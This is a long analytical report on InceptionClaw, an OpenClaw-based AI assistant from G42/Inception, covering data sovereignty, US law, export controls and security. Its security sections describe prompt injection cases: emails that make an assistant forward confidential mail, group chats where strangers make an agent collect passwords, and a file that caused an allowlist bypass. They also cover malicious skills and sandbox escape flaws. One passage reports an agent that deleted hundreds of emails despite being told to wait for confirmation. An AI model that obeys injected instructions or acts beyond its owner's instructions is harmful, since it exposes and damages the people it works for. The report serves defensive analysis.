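A week before the launch, Inception called itself a "homegrown AI product company" in Zawya's *Inception to showcase next generation AI products*. Rajah's phrase "fully homegrown" goes further, since he also told Ibrahim that InceptionClaw was developed entirely in the UAE, though with some open-source components. G42 and Inception both call the assistant "UAE-native", and Inception's product page, which uses that term, also says the assistant is "built on OpenClaw".

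OpenClaw has a much larger role in InceptionClaw than the phrase "some open-source components" suggests, since nearly all commercial software includes free code, usually for routine jobs such as handling dates or compressing files. OpenClaw provides the loop that lets a model use tools, and it came with skills, stored memory, scheduled runs and delivery to chat apps, including Teams. Most of what makes InceptionClaw proactive was therefore available to anyone for free before Inception launched it. OpenAI's models, running on Microsoft's cloud, determine what InceptionClaw looks up and writes.

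Inception plausibly added the parts that let an organisation manage a program made for personal use. These would include Catalyst, the review of skills, the separation of users' credentials, and the link to UAE Pass, the national digital identity, which the product sheet lists for government customers. A ministry would need these parts before it could give OpenClaw to its staff. Inception has published the least about them, so an outsider can't judge how much it has built or how well it works.

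Seraj, an Arabic model on Compass, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that uses specialist text from Inception to improve its Modern Standard Arabic. Core42 runs it in the UAE region. Inception helped develop a more homegrown alternative, Jais, from the start, but Core42 retired its Jais 30B model in March 2026, seven weeks before InceptionClaw's launch.

Inception could make the assistant more local by changing the model, since OpenClaw can work with many. Compass offers a version of K2 Think, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, on Core42's own cloud in the UAE. This version is fairly small, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and an assistant that depended on it might do worse at long tasks. The larger K2 Think V2 has 70 billion, but Compass runs it in the United States. A ministry could also choose an American model that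 Compass offers in the UAE.

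## What does "sovereign" mean here, and does the data stay in the UAE?

Some of the data that InceptionClaw handles probably stay in the UAE, but the public documents don't support the claim that all of them do. Core42 can supply a suitable language model from inside the country. Several of the services the assistant connects to belong to foreign companies, though, and G42 hasn't said where they process a customer's data. Location is also only one of four questions that the word "sovereign" can cover:

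- Where do computers store and process the data?
- Who operates those computers and can log in to them?
- Which governments can order someone to hand the data over?
- Who can withdraw the chips, models or software?

A server in Abu Dhabi can pass the first test and fail the other three, because an American company may run it, an American court may have power over that company, and its chips may have needed the US government's permission. In December 2026, Jaafar Al Hashimi, Core42's acting vice president for government relations, told Al Bayan that one common mistake organisations make is confusing data residency with sovereignty, which also covers access and operational control.

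Sellers make it too. The announcement of a computing service from Core42 and the telecoms company e& UAE, carried by GDN Online, promises "full compliance with sovereignty requirements through in-country data residency". G42 calls InceptionClaw "sovereign by architecture", but its specific promise is that all data stay within UAE jurisdiction. That promise covers the first question and part of the third.

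### Greenshield and the Digital Embassies

The promise relies on Greenshield, a set of controls that G42 (2026) introduced at Davos in January together with a legal framework called Digital Embassies. The two are meant to let a government keep its data under its own law while using computers in another country.

Digital Embassies are the legal half, in which two governments agree in advance whose law applies to a system and who has authority over it. Estonia set a precedent in 2017 when it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases in a data centre there, with protections similar to those of an embassy. Core42 runs Greenshield, the technical half, which covers identity and access, data handling, security, compliance, auditing and continuity of service.

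Suppose a small country has no data centre suitable for AI and rents computers from Core42 in Abu Dhabi. Under the agreement between the two governments, the country's own law would govern its health records. Greenshield would restrict access to people the country has approved, log what they do and apply the same rules if the system moves to another site.

This design makes location less important, which is awkward for a promise to keep data in the UAE. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said that Greenshield runs on a network that includes clusters in North America, Europe and the UAE, so "under Greenshield" doesn't establish which country the data are in. "Within UAE jurisdiction" is also a weaker promise than "within the UAE", because a digital embassy is meant to extend a state's jurisdiction to computers abroad.

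The difference matters for InceptionClaw because Core42 offers some GPT-5.x models from the UAE and others from Sweden. If the assistant used a model in Sweden, G42 could perhaps argue that UAE jurisdiction applied. But technical controls can't override a Swedish court order, so the argument would depend on an agreement between the UAE and Sweden. In January G42 said that discussions with partner countries were advancing, but it named no signed agreement.

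The simpler reading is that G42 meant a model hosted in the UAE, and one was available at launch. A customer could settle this with a contract that names the permitted data centres and requires the customer's consent before Inception changes the model.

### Following an email and an audio briefing

Suppose a supplier in Paris emails an official at a ministry in Abu Dhabi about a delayed contract. Whether or not the ministry uses InceptionClaw, the email first reaches its Microsoft 365 mailbox. Microsoft has had data centres in the UAE since 2019 and can store local organisations' mail there, but whether it does so for the ministry depends on their contract.

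The assistant then reads the email through its Microsoft connector. This can create a second copy in OpenClaw's transcripts and notes. G42's promise most clearly covers this copy, since it belongs to Inception's own platform.

To summarise the email, the assistant sends the email's text to a language model through Compass. If that model were GPT-5.5, the text would go to Sweden even if every other step took place in Abu Dhabi.

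The finished summary goes to Teams, email or a messaging app that G42 doesn't name. If the app were WhatsApp, the summary would pass through Meta's systems. The official may also open it on a phone in Geneva. No supplier can prevent that without making the assistant much less useful, but it means "all data" can't be taken literally.

Audio briefings require a further step, because a speech service, probably ElevenLabs, must receive the text to make the recording. In 2025 ElevenLabs stored data in the United States by default and offered large customers storage in the European Union or India instead. It may have added a UAE option since then, or Inception may have a private arrangement, but neither company has announced one for this product. The briefing could be more sensitive than any single email because it collects the week's most important matters.

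The other two named connectors, Monday.com and X, raise different problems. Monday.com is an Israeli company that in 2025 let customers store their data in the United States, the European Union or Australia. A ministry that tracks its projects on Monday.com may already have sent that data abroad before it bought an assistant. X mostly supplies public posts, which need no protection, but the search terms can be revealing. For example, a search for a foreign minister's name shortly before an unannounced meeting could suggest to X that the meeting is planned.

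In its release, G42 presents the promise as a result of running on Catalyst with Compass models, and it doesn't mention ElevenLabs or X. The promise may therefore cover the platform and the model but not every service the customer connects. If so, "all data" is misleading, and a buyer would need a list of every company that receives text, with a location for each.

### Whose law can compel disclosure?

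The UAE's main privacy law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, exempts government data and the public bodies that control or process personal data. Most of what a minister's AI assistant reads would therefore fall outside the law, and the government's own classification and security rules would apply.

The statute does apply to many private companies, but it lets them send personal data to countries with adequate protection, or elsewhere on the basis of contracts, consent or other grounds. Some sectors have stricter rules. For example, a 2019 federal law restricts sending health data abroad. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own data protection laws. A UAE-based assistant may therefore solve a legal problem for a hospital, while an ordinary trading company may choose one mostly out of preference.

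The US CLOUD Act of 2018 can give American authorities access to some of the same data through Microsoft. Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. The law grew out of a dispute over a very similar arrangement. In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails, and Microsoft refused to hand over those it stored in Dublin. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Act.

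Moving a mailbox from Dublin to Dubai doesn't change the result of that test. Microsoft hosts the original email and almost certainly runs the GPT-5.x models that process it for InceptionClaw. To obtain the contents of emails under the Act, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence of a crime, and the provider can challenge it. For a foreign ministry, intelligence law is probably the greater concern. Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 so that the government could collect the communications of non-Americans abroad with the help of American providers.

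Encryption only partly solves this problem. If the ministry holds the only key to a stored file, Microsoft can hand over only unreadable data. But the text must be decrypted for a language model to summarize it. Providers can limit who sees the decrypted text and delete it quickly. A buyer would need to know how long Microsoft and Core42 keep the text sent to the model, which matters more here than where the data center is.

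A ministry that uses Microsoft 365 already accepts that American law can reach its correspondence. InceptionClaw can't remove that exposure, and it adds Inception and Core42 to the companies that handle the mail. Its location is an advantage over an assistant that processes everything in the United States. The advantage over Microsoft's own Copilot is less clear, because Copilot can also process data in the UAE.

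### Who can withdraw the chips, models or software?

The US government controls the supply of the most advanced AI chips. In 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips. The July 2026 rule then let G42 and Core42 buy chips without individual licences. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), this authorisation expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives further notice. If G42 and Core42 haven't become US companies by then, they must apply to keep the authorisation.

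The rule doesn't define what it means to "become U.S. companies", as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option in the report is creating a new company in the United States. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), which retells the Bloomberg report, stresses that the talks are unconfirmed and that G42 declined to comment.

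An American owner or legal home could secure access to the chips, but it would also strengthen the case that the CLOUD Act applies to G42 and Core42 directly. Customers who chose InceptionClaw because its supplier was Emirati might then find that US authorities could order that supplier to hand over their data, the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

If the authorisation lapsed, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, but new purchases would be slower and less certain. The effect on InceptionClaw would depend on whose chips it uses. The Federal Register lists Microsoft and OpenAI among the approved American companies and gives no expiry date for them. The GPT-5.x models on Microsoft's cloud are therefore less exposed to the April deadline than models on Core42's own machines, such as the more homegrown K2 Think.

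A ministry could avoid G42's deadline by buying chips itself, because the rule's approval for UAE government agencies has no expiry date. The approval doesn't cover their contractors or state-owned companies. The ministry would have to be the real user of the machines and would need people to run them.

Core42 can spread some of the risk among manufacturers. Its cloud has more than 86,000 AI chips in data centres worldwide and offers hardware from Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Microsoft and Cerebras, according to Middle East AI News' *e& UAE, Core42 launch sovereign AI compute platform*. Having several suppliers helps if one runs short, but it offers little protection against a change in American export policy, since all five are American.

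The models are easier to withdraw than the chips because customers never hold a copy of GPT-5.x. Microsoft or OpenAI could end access, and the assistant would then stop working until Inception connected another model. OpenClaw has the least claim to be Emirati of InceptionClaw's parts, but it is the hardest to withdraw, because Inception has the code under a permanent free licence and no government or company can switch off the copy it runs.

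American influence also extends to how G42 runs its data centres. According to TNW, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". The system would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's UAE clusters in breach of export rules. In April the State Department said, more cautiously, that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

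Monitoring who uses a chip is different from reading the data on it, and neither description of the system mentions access to customers' files. But even a list of customers and their computing use can be sensitive for a defence or intelligence agency, so a government buyer could reasonably ask what American officials would see.

### What Secret and Top Secret work requires

Core42 doesn't consider all its clouds equally suitable for sensitive work. Al Hashimi told Al Bayan that the choice of cloud depends mainly on how a government body has classified its data, and that each body is responsible for its own classification. The English names of the second and third classes below are translated from Arabic.

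| Class of data | Cloud, according to Core42 |
|---|---|
| Open | Sovereign Public Cloud, built with Microsoft |
| Limited circulation | Sovereign Public Cloud |
| Restricted circulation | Sovereign Public Cloud or Signature, depending on the risk |
| Secret | Signature only |
| Top Secret | Signature only |

The Sovereign Public Cloud grew out of a multi-year agreement that the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement signed with Microsoft and Core42 in March 2025. Al Hashimi said the cloud now supports more than 47 government bodies and over 11 million digital transactions and interactions a day.

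Core42 runs its *Signature Private Cloud* without Microsoft. On the product page, it promises that the data stay in G42-owned data centres in the UAE, that cleared staff inside the country do all the work, and that nobody can administer the system from abroad. Core42 manages the encryption keys locally. Customers with Top Secret data get an air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks. Customers with Secret data can use a version with a few tightly controlled connections.

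In September 2026, Core42 signed a memorandum of understanding with the UAE's federal Cyber Security Council to develop Signature as an AI cloud, Aletihad reported in its Arabic edition. The work concerns Secret and Top Secret government systems, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). Such a memorandum usually records an intention rather than a finished service, but the agreement suggests that the state wants something stricter than a Microsoft-based cloud for its most sensitive AI work.

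Under Core42's rule, InceptionClaw in the form G42 announced shouldn't read Secret or Top Secret material, because its GPT-5.x models run on Microsoft's cloud, which Core42 assigns to lower classes of data. The rule would be easy to enforce if officials kept each class in a separate system. If they don't, one misclassified attachment in an ordinary mailbox would send secret text to the model, because the assistant reads the mailbox continuously.

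A version for Signature would need a model that Core42 can install on its own machines, such as K2 Think or one of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models. In an air-gapped system, it couldn't use X, ElevenLabs or the ordinary online version of Microsoft 365. It could still summarise documents and internal mail, but much of the convenience that Inception advertises depends on those connections. Inception hasn't explained which model or functions a version installed on a government's own premises would keep.

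Even Signature still depends on foreign suppliers. Core42 builds it with hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Dell and with Red Hat OpenStack, cloud software from an American company. Core42 says that the stack contains no "foreign-controlled" software in its critical path, because the code is open source. That is a reasonable answer to the risk of someone switching the software off, since Core42 could inspect and keep using the code it has, but it doesn't guarantee updates, support or replacement chips. An isolated system could probably keep running for months or years after a cut-off, whereas an assistant that relies on GPT-5.x could stop the same day.

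### Are local hosting and contracts enough?

Core42 and G42 argue that a government can use foreign technology and keep control of it. In an interview with Ahmad (2025), Core42 said that customers could use the most advanced cloud and AI technology while their data and operations remained "fully protected within national frameworks". Al Hashimi makes the more modest and more convincing claim that only a small group of highly sensitive systems needs the greatest degree of sovereignty, and that protection should match the sensitivity of the data.

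The practical case for this arrangement is good. The best models are American, and a ministry that refused them would get a weaker assistant. Most official correspondence concerns appointments, invoices and drafts that no foreign government would go to court to obtain. Local hosting also makes it easier for Emirati regulators to inspect the system and for customers to enforce contracts. Staff without an approved assistant may paste documents into public chatbots, a danger that Al Hashimi also mentions. InceptionClaw on a Microsoft cloud in the UAE could be a considerable improvement on that.

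Core42 also sees the American partnership as a source of safety. Its chief executive said the July export decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The decision gives both governments a reason to keep the arrangement working.

The opposing case is that Washington can change its permission faster than a government can replace its technology. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) warns that the export decision may be vulnerable if relationships in the region shift or the leadership in Washington changes. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the decision on the day it was announced. She cited reports that technology might reach China and the fact that G42's royal backer had bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and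 military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes.

TNW argues more broadly that G42 has given up Huawei equipment, accepted monitoring and possibly begun to consider American ownership, and that each concession has gained it only temporary access. The timing supports this reading, since G42's chip deadline would fall within the first year of a three-year InceptionClaw contract signed at the May launch.

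Local hosting also exposes data to physical attack. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. A government that keeps every copy of its data at home could lose them all in one attack or power failure. Keeping copies in a friendly country would protect against this, which is the best argument for Digital Embassies and also an argument against the strict promise that data never leave the UAE.

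The disagreement is partly about which risks a ministry is worried about. UAE hosting and a detailed contract offer substantial protection against careless handling or a breach of local rules, but much less against an American investigation, a diplomatic dispute or an export ban. For routine work in the Emirati government, the first group of risks is probably more pressing, so local hosting seems good enough. It seems inadequate for officials who negotiate with the United States, because the systems that process their notes depend on American companies.

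Al Hashimi told Al Bayan that ordinary compliance certificates give no lasting guarantee of sovereignty, and that the real measure is how well the controls work in daily use. Core42 sells a self-assessment tool, Insight, that connects requirements to more than 1,000 technical controls from 22 compliance and governance frameworks. A customer could check InceptionClaw more directly by tracing a test email through every system that receives it and comparing the result with the contract.

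### Whom does sovereignty protect?

The Emirati state gains the most from this kind of sovereignty. If the data and their main operators are in the UAE, Emirati courts and security agencies can demand access without asking another government for help. A ministry's interests can differ from those of the security agencies or, if the ministry is federal, from those of Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman is close to both the agencies and Abu Dhabi. To protect its data from other parts of government, a ministry would need its own encryption keys and administrators, and contract terms that limit what Inception can disclose.

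If a foreign government bought InceptionClaw on the announced terms, the promise that "all data stays within UAE jurisdiction" would make its data subject to Emirati law. Kenya's foreign ministry, for example, would need a separate version to keep its correspondence under Kenyan law, either hosted in Kenya or covered by a Digital Embassies agreement. The May announcement doesn't offer such a version.

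Individual officials benefit least from sovereignty. Keeping data in the UAE doesn't stop an employer from reading an employee's mail, and the controls that Inception advertises for organisations may make supervision easier. An administrator with access to the assistant's records could see what an official asked it, which messages it treated as urgent and what it stored about colleagues. The UAE's privacy statute exempts government bodies, so officials can't rely on it for a right to see or delete this material.

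People who write to the official are in a similar position. A citizen who emails a ministry about a medical problem hasn't agreed to let an assistant summarise the message or keep a note of it. Inception hasn't published how long the assistant keeps such notes, who can read them or what happens to them when an official changes jobs.

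## Why is an assistant with access to an inbox a security risk?

G42 wrote its launch text partly for buyers worried by "Gartner's recent warnings about credential exposure in unmanaged deployments". Gartner is an American research firm that advises large organisations on technology. G42 doesn't name the software, but the warnings were almost certainly about OpenClaw, the program that InceptionClaw runs on.

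### What Gartner warned about

CSO Online's *What CISOs need to know about the OpenClaw security nightmare* (2026) reports that in late January 2026 Gartner wrote that OpenClaw's popularity showed how much people wanted AI agents, but that the software "exposes major security risks". Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reports that Gartner also called the risks "unacceptable" and the design "insecure by default".

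An assistant that checks a mailbox every half hour has to keep a credential at hand, such as a password or an access token, to get into the account. OpenClaw stored credentials as unencrypted text, so an intruder on the computer could copy them and open the same accounts from somewhere else. Gartner also warned about OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, and about flaws that let outsiders run commands on a computer within hours of OpenClaw's installation.

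Gartner advised companies to block OpenClaw downloads and traffic and to replace any company credentials the software had already used. It said companies that still allowed OpenClaw should run it only on isolated test machines, with throwaway credentials and no unvetted skills.

An executive's assistant can't meet the condition about throwaway credentials, because it is useless without the executive's real mailbox. G42's word "unmanaged" is still a fair distinction, because Gartner was mainly worried about copies that employees installed without permission. Gartner later explained how to use OpenClaw safely in *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), a Chinese-language webinar recorded six days after InceptionClaw's launch, because employees were increasingly asking for the software.

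### Private mail, strangers' text and a way out

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* adds lasting memory as a fourth danger, because an agent can store a harmful instruction and act on it days later. InceptionClaw has all four features, according to Inception's description.

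An inbox holds confidential emails, and anyone who knows the address can send a message to it. If an assistant can read the inbox and send email, a stranger could send a message containing instructions that cause the assistant to forward confidential emails to them.

Prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads. For example, a message that looks like a supplier's query might include a line telling the assistant to forward recent correspondence about the contract. ISACA's *Agentic AI Evolution and the Security Claw* explains that the attack needs no flaw in the software and that any source the agent reads can carry it.

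A language model can't reliably tell instructions from content because it receives both in the same stream of text. A developer can label an email as untrusted, but the label is also text, and the model has learned to respect it usually, not always. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command, but today's language models have no equivalent separation.

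Many instructions in emails are legitimate. An official who tells the assistant to "deal with Sara's email" wants it to do what Sara asks. But "Please send me the latest draft" reads the same whether it comes from Sara or from someone impersonating her, so the assistant has to check who sent it and what that person is allowed to see.

Training makes models better at resisting such attacks, but an attacker can keep trying with almost no effort. If a model obeyed 1% of malicious emails (an invented figure) and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

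Tests on OpenClaw show that the danger exists in practice. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Varonis in which phishing messages, which impersonate a trusted sender, deceived an OpenClaw agent and exposed user data. Similarly, in Wajo's test, private details reached the wrong person in half of the email runs about confidentiality.

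Shared chats pose another risk. The security company Noma found that an OpenClaw agent in a Discord, Telegram or WhatsApp group treated other members' instructions as its owner's. According to Noma, a stranger could have the agent collect passwords and send them out within 30 seconds, while everything looked normal to the targeted company's security team. InceptionClaw delivers its results through Teams, where group conversations are common, so a buyer would want to know whose instructions it follows there.

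Zenity Labs used prompt injection to gain lasting control of an OpenClaw agent through the software's ordinary features. Zenity's Chris Hughes called the underlying problem "unsolved". Like most companies that have examined OpenClaw, Zenity and Noma sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise alarming results. But they demonstrated specific failures that others could check.

An injected instruction can do damage even if the assistant sends nothing. It might lead the model to leave a competitor's bid out of the morning brief or put a false deadline at the top. A minister who read the brief would be misinformed, and requiring a person to approve outgoing messages would not prevent this.

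*OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, discusses a "Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three risky abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data, and acting on the outside world. An assistant that only drafted replies, and left the official to send them, would come close to meeting the rule. InceptionClaw also sends messages, so a person would need to supervise the sending.

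### Control panels open to the internet

Owners manage OpenClaw through a control panel in a web browser, and many left that panel reachable from the internet. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that outsiders could then read a badly configured agent's settings (Krebs on Security, 2026).

The security-rating company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels in early 2026. It first found 40,214 exposed copies at 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reported a later count of 42,900 addresses in 82 countries, with 15,200 copies open to complete takeover.

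Other researchers got different numbers. Maor Dayan found more than 42,000 exposed copies, and 93% of those he verified had a critical flaw that let people bypass the login. In May the security company Cyera cited counts of about 65,000 public servers from one internet-scanning service and 180,000 from another. The true figure is uncertain, but there is no sign in these counts that the problem was going away.

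An exposed panel doesn't prove that anyone broke in. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the copies in its first count to earlier breaches, but that link doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

Dayan called the episode "the largest security incident in sovereign AI history". By "sovereign" he presumably meant AI that people run on their own machines instead of a large company's servers. Running AI this way doesn't in itself protect people, since these owners had full control of their agents and left them exposed.

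### Malicious skills in the marketplace

ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, let people publish skills with little vetting. For Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills on the site, then checked every finding himself. He found 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the total, and 335 of them apparently came from a single campaign. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, or about 8%.

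Most of these skills looked useful but came with instructions to install an extra program, which stole passwords and files. Seventeen were advertised as connecting the agent to Google's email, calendar and document services, the kind of access an executive assistant needs. One looked like a weather tool but sent the agent's credentials to a stranger. The credentials were easy to steal because they were stored unencrypted.

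Estimates of how many skills were malicious vary widely. Bitdefender put the share at about 17% in the first weeks, according to Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks. Snyk scanned nearly 4,000 skills and confirmed malicious code in 76, or about 2%. It also found critical security weaknesses in 534, or 13.4%, many probably due to carelessness. The companies scanned at different times and may have defined "malicious" differently, which could explain the difference in their estimates.

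A skill's popularity didn't show that it was safe either. O'Reilly published a demonstration skill and inflated its download count to over 4,000, which made it the most downloaded on the site. Developers in seven countries ran it. A malicious skill can do so much harm because OpenClaw doesn't separate a skill's powers from the agent's, so the skill can read any mailbox the agent can.

### The four linked flaws of May 2026

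On 15 May 2026, ten days after InceptionClaw's launch, Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) disclosed four flaws in OpenClaw's own code. Two concerned the sandbox, a closed-off area meant to limit which files an agent can access.

| Severity | What failed | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | The sandbox checked where a file was, then wrote to it a moment later, when the location could have changed | A way to alter files outside the sandbox |
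| 8.8 | A command could pass the safety check and still reveal secret values | Passwords and access tokens |
| 7.8 | OpenClaw accepted a program's claim to be acting for the owner without verifying it | The owner's control over settings and scheduled jobs |
| 7.7 | The sandbox had the same timing problem when it read files | Private files outside the sandbox |

An attacker first needed a foothold in the sandbox, which a malicious plugin or a prompt injection could provide. The attacker could then combine the flaws to steal credentials, take over the owner's powers and leave a hidden way back in. Each step would look like the agent's normal work, so ordinary security software might miss it.

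Cyera reported the flaws in April to OpenClaw's maintainers, who released fixes on 23 April, 12 days before InceptionClaw's launch. Any copy without those fixes was vulnerable. It isn't known which version of OpenClaw InceptionClaw launched with, or whether it used the sandbox that contained two of the flaws.

The danger may be smaller than the highest score suggests. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) lists a second score of 6.3 for each of the two sandbox flaws. Cyera, which sells tools for finding this kind of exposure, describes no real attack that used the chain. Still, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, thought the disclosure serious enough to pass on in *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*.

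### When no attacker is involved

In one of the best-known OpenClaw failures, an agent deleted hundreds of emails from the main inbox of Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, according to TechTarget. She had told it to wait for confirmation before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, she said, "like I was defusing a bomb".

Her instruction to wait was only text, which the model can misread and OpenClaw can lose when it summarises a long conversation. A block in the surrounding software is much stronger because it prevents the deletion until someone lifts it, whatever the model produces.

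### Careless owners or an unsafe design?

OpenClaw's users arguably caused many of these problems. SecurityScorecard blamed the exposed panels on widespread misconfiguration. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argues that the immediate danger comes from excessive access and exposed computers, and that fears of agents acting on their own are a distraction.

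OpenClaw's maintainers also complain about bad security reports. In a post on the project's security work, they counted 109 reports that the senders had rated critical, of which they had closed 95, or 87%, as invalid. Some only pointed out that an agent runs commands, which it is designed to do. The complaint is reasonable, but the maintainers were judging reports about their own software, and the other 14 were still a lot of critical flaws for a program less than a year old.

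The defence is weaker where the software's default settings made the mistakes likely. If tens of thousands of people leave the same panel exposed, the design is partly to blame. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, also pinned a post on X that read, "Confession: I ship code I never read." Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* acknowledges that OpenClaw has some safeguards, but concludes that even experienced organisations would struggle to make it safe while keeping it useful, and that it should run in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data.

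OpenClaw 2.0, the August release, improved the code more than the default settings. The security firm Trail of Bits had audited OpenClaw in a programme run by OpenAI and confirmed 24 flaws, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The firm rated two flaws high and none critical, and the maintainers fixed every one that needed action. Some again involved a gap between what the software had checked and what it later did. In others, permissions didn't carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next. An official who leaves a ministry, for example, should lose access at once, even if the assistant is halfway through a job.

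The Register, a technology news site, reviewed OpenClaw 2.0 the day after its release, under a headline that called its security a "slow-burning" dumpster fire. The reviewer found that OpenClaw still didn't turn on the sandbox automatically or encrypt stored passwords and keys. The new version also lets several people share a session with no network or file-system barriers between them. The reviewer concluded that OpenClaw had become easier to install but still wasn't secure by default. Insecure defaults are less of a problem for a company like Inception than for a hobbyist, because a professional team can change them if it knows about every one that matters.

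### How governments reacted

The Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw on 12 February 2026. In March, China moved to restrict OpenClaw in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing data leaks and unauthorised deletion. Inception markets its OpenClaw-based assistant to the same kinds of organisation.

While China was restricting OpenClaw, local governments in several of the country's technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it. The two policies are compatible if the state treats companies experimenting with OpenClaw differently from officials using it on their computers.

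Bans are also hard to enforce. The security company Token found that employees at 22% of its customers were actively using OpenClaw during one week in early 2026. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* argues that workers who lose access to one agent will move to another, and that companies need a way to manage the risk. Adversa AI has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument supports using an approved product such as InceptionClaw.

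### What InceptionClaw may have inherited

The people who set up the exposed panels left them open to the public internet, and a competent operator would keep InceptionClaw's panel off it. ClawHub's malicious skills threaten only the copies that install them. Inception says it reviews the skills in its own marketplace.

OpenClaw stores credentials unencrypted, so any product built on it has the same weakness until its developers replace the storage method. These products also inherit other flaws in OpenClaw's code, and the fixes often reach them late. A company that has modified its copy may have to adapt and test each fix, while attackers can study the published fix to learn what was wrong. Version 2.0 also changes how OpenClaw stores conversations, and Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advises users to make a backup before upgrading. Inception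 could put off that upgrade for a while, because the maintainers also added the Trail of Bits fixes to an older version with long-term support.

Prompt injection would remain a risk even if Inception replaced OpenClaw, because the weakness lies in the language model. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that such risks are common to agents in general, and that OpenClaw amplifies them through its broad permissions and lasting memory.

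A shared service could also expose more people at once. If Inception stored the credentials of 300 officials together, a single theft could open the correspondence of a whole ministry, while a hobbyist who loses a credentials file exposes only one person's accounts.

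## Which of these risks do its safeguards address?

If InceptionClaw's safeguards work as their names suggest, they deal fairly well with stolen credentials, exposed control panels and malicious skills. They offer less protection against prompt injection and against officials who approve requests without reading them closely. In its product sheet, Inception lists eight layers of security:

- agent-as-employee isolation
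- infrastructure isolation
- zero-trust network access
- managed secrets vault
- curated skill marketplace
- tiered skill risk model
- prompt injection defence
- human-in-the-loop inbox

Inception lists InceptionClaw's safeguards only by name. G42's press release also lists cryptographically signed skills, a tamper-proof audit trail and spending limits. Neither company has published how it built any of these safeguards, so a buyer can only judge them by how such techniques usually work.

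### Limiting what the assistant can reach

Agent-as-employee isolation usually means that each assistant has its own account and permissions, like a new member of staff, instead of sharing one powerful account. G42 promises "isolated credentials" for each user. With that separation, an attacker who took over one official's assistant would get that official's mail and files but nobody else's. That would still be a serious breach if the official were a minister. Inception also advertises memory across users, which could weaken the separation because a malicious instruction saved there might reach a colleague's assistant.

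Infrastructure isolation separates the machines the assistants run on. A common method is to give each assistant a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which is harder to escape than a sandbox like OpenClaw's. Isolation can limit the damage from flaws like the four that Cyera found. It does not prevent leaks through permitted channels, since an assistant on an isolated machine can still email a confidential file to the wrong person.

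Zero-trust network access checks the user and device behind every connection, even those from inside the office network. This would keep strangers away from InceptionClaw's control panel. It wouldn't stop a malicious email, which arrives through the ordinary mail system.

Operators often add a list of outside services that the assistant may contact. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how such a list failed in Cowork, the company's assistant for office work. The list had to include Anthropic's own service. A malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's documents there, using a key to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now accepts only the key that belongs to the user's own session. InceptionClaw must be able to contact Microsoft 365, which can deliver mail to anyone, so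 a list of approved services would give it little protection by itself.

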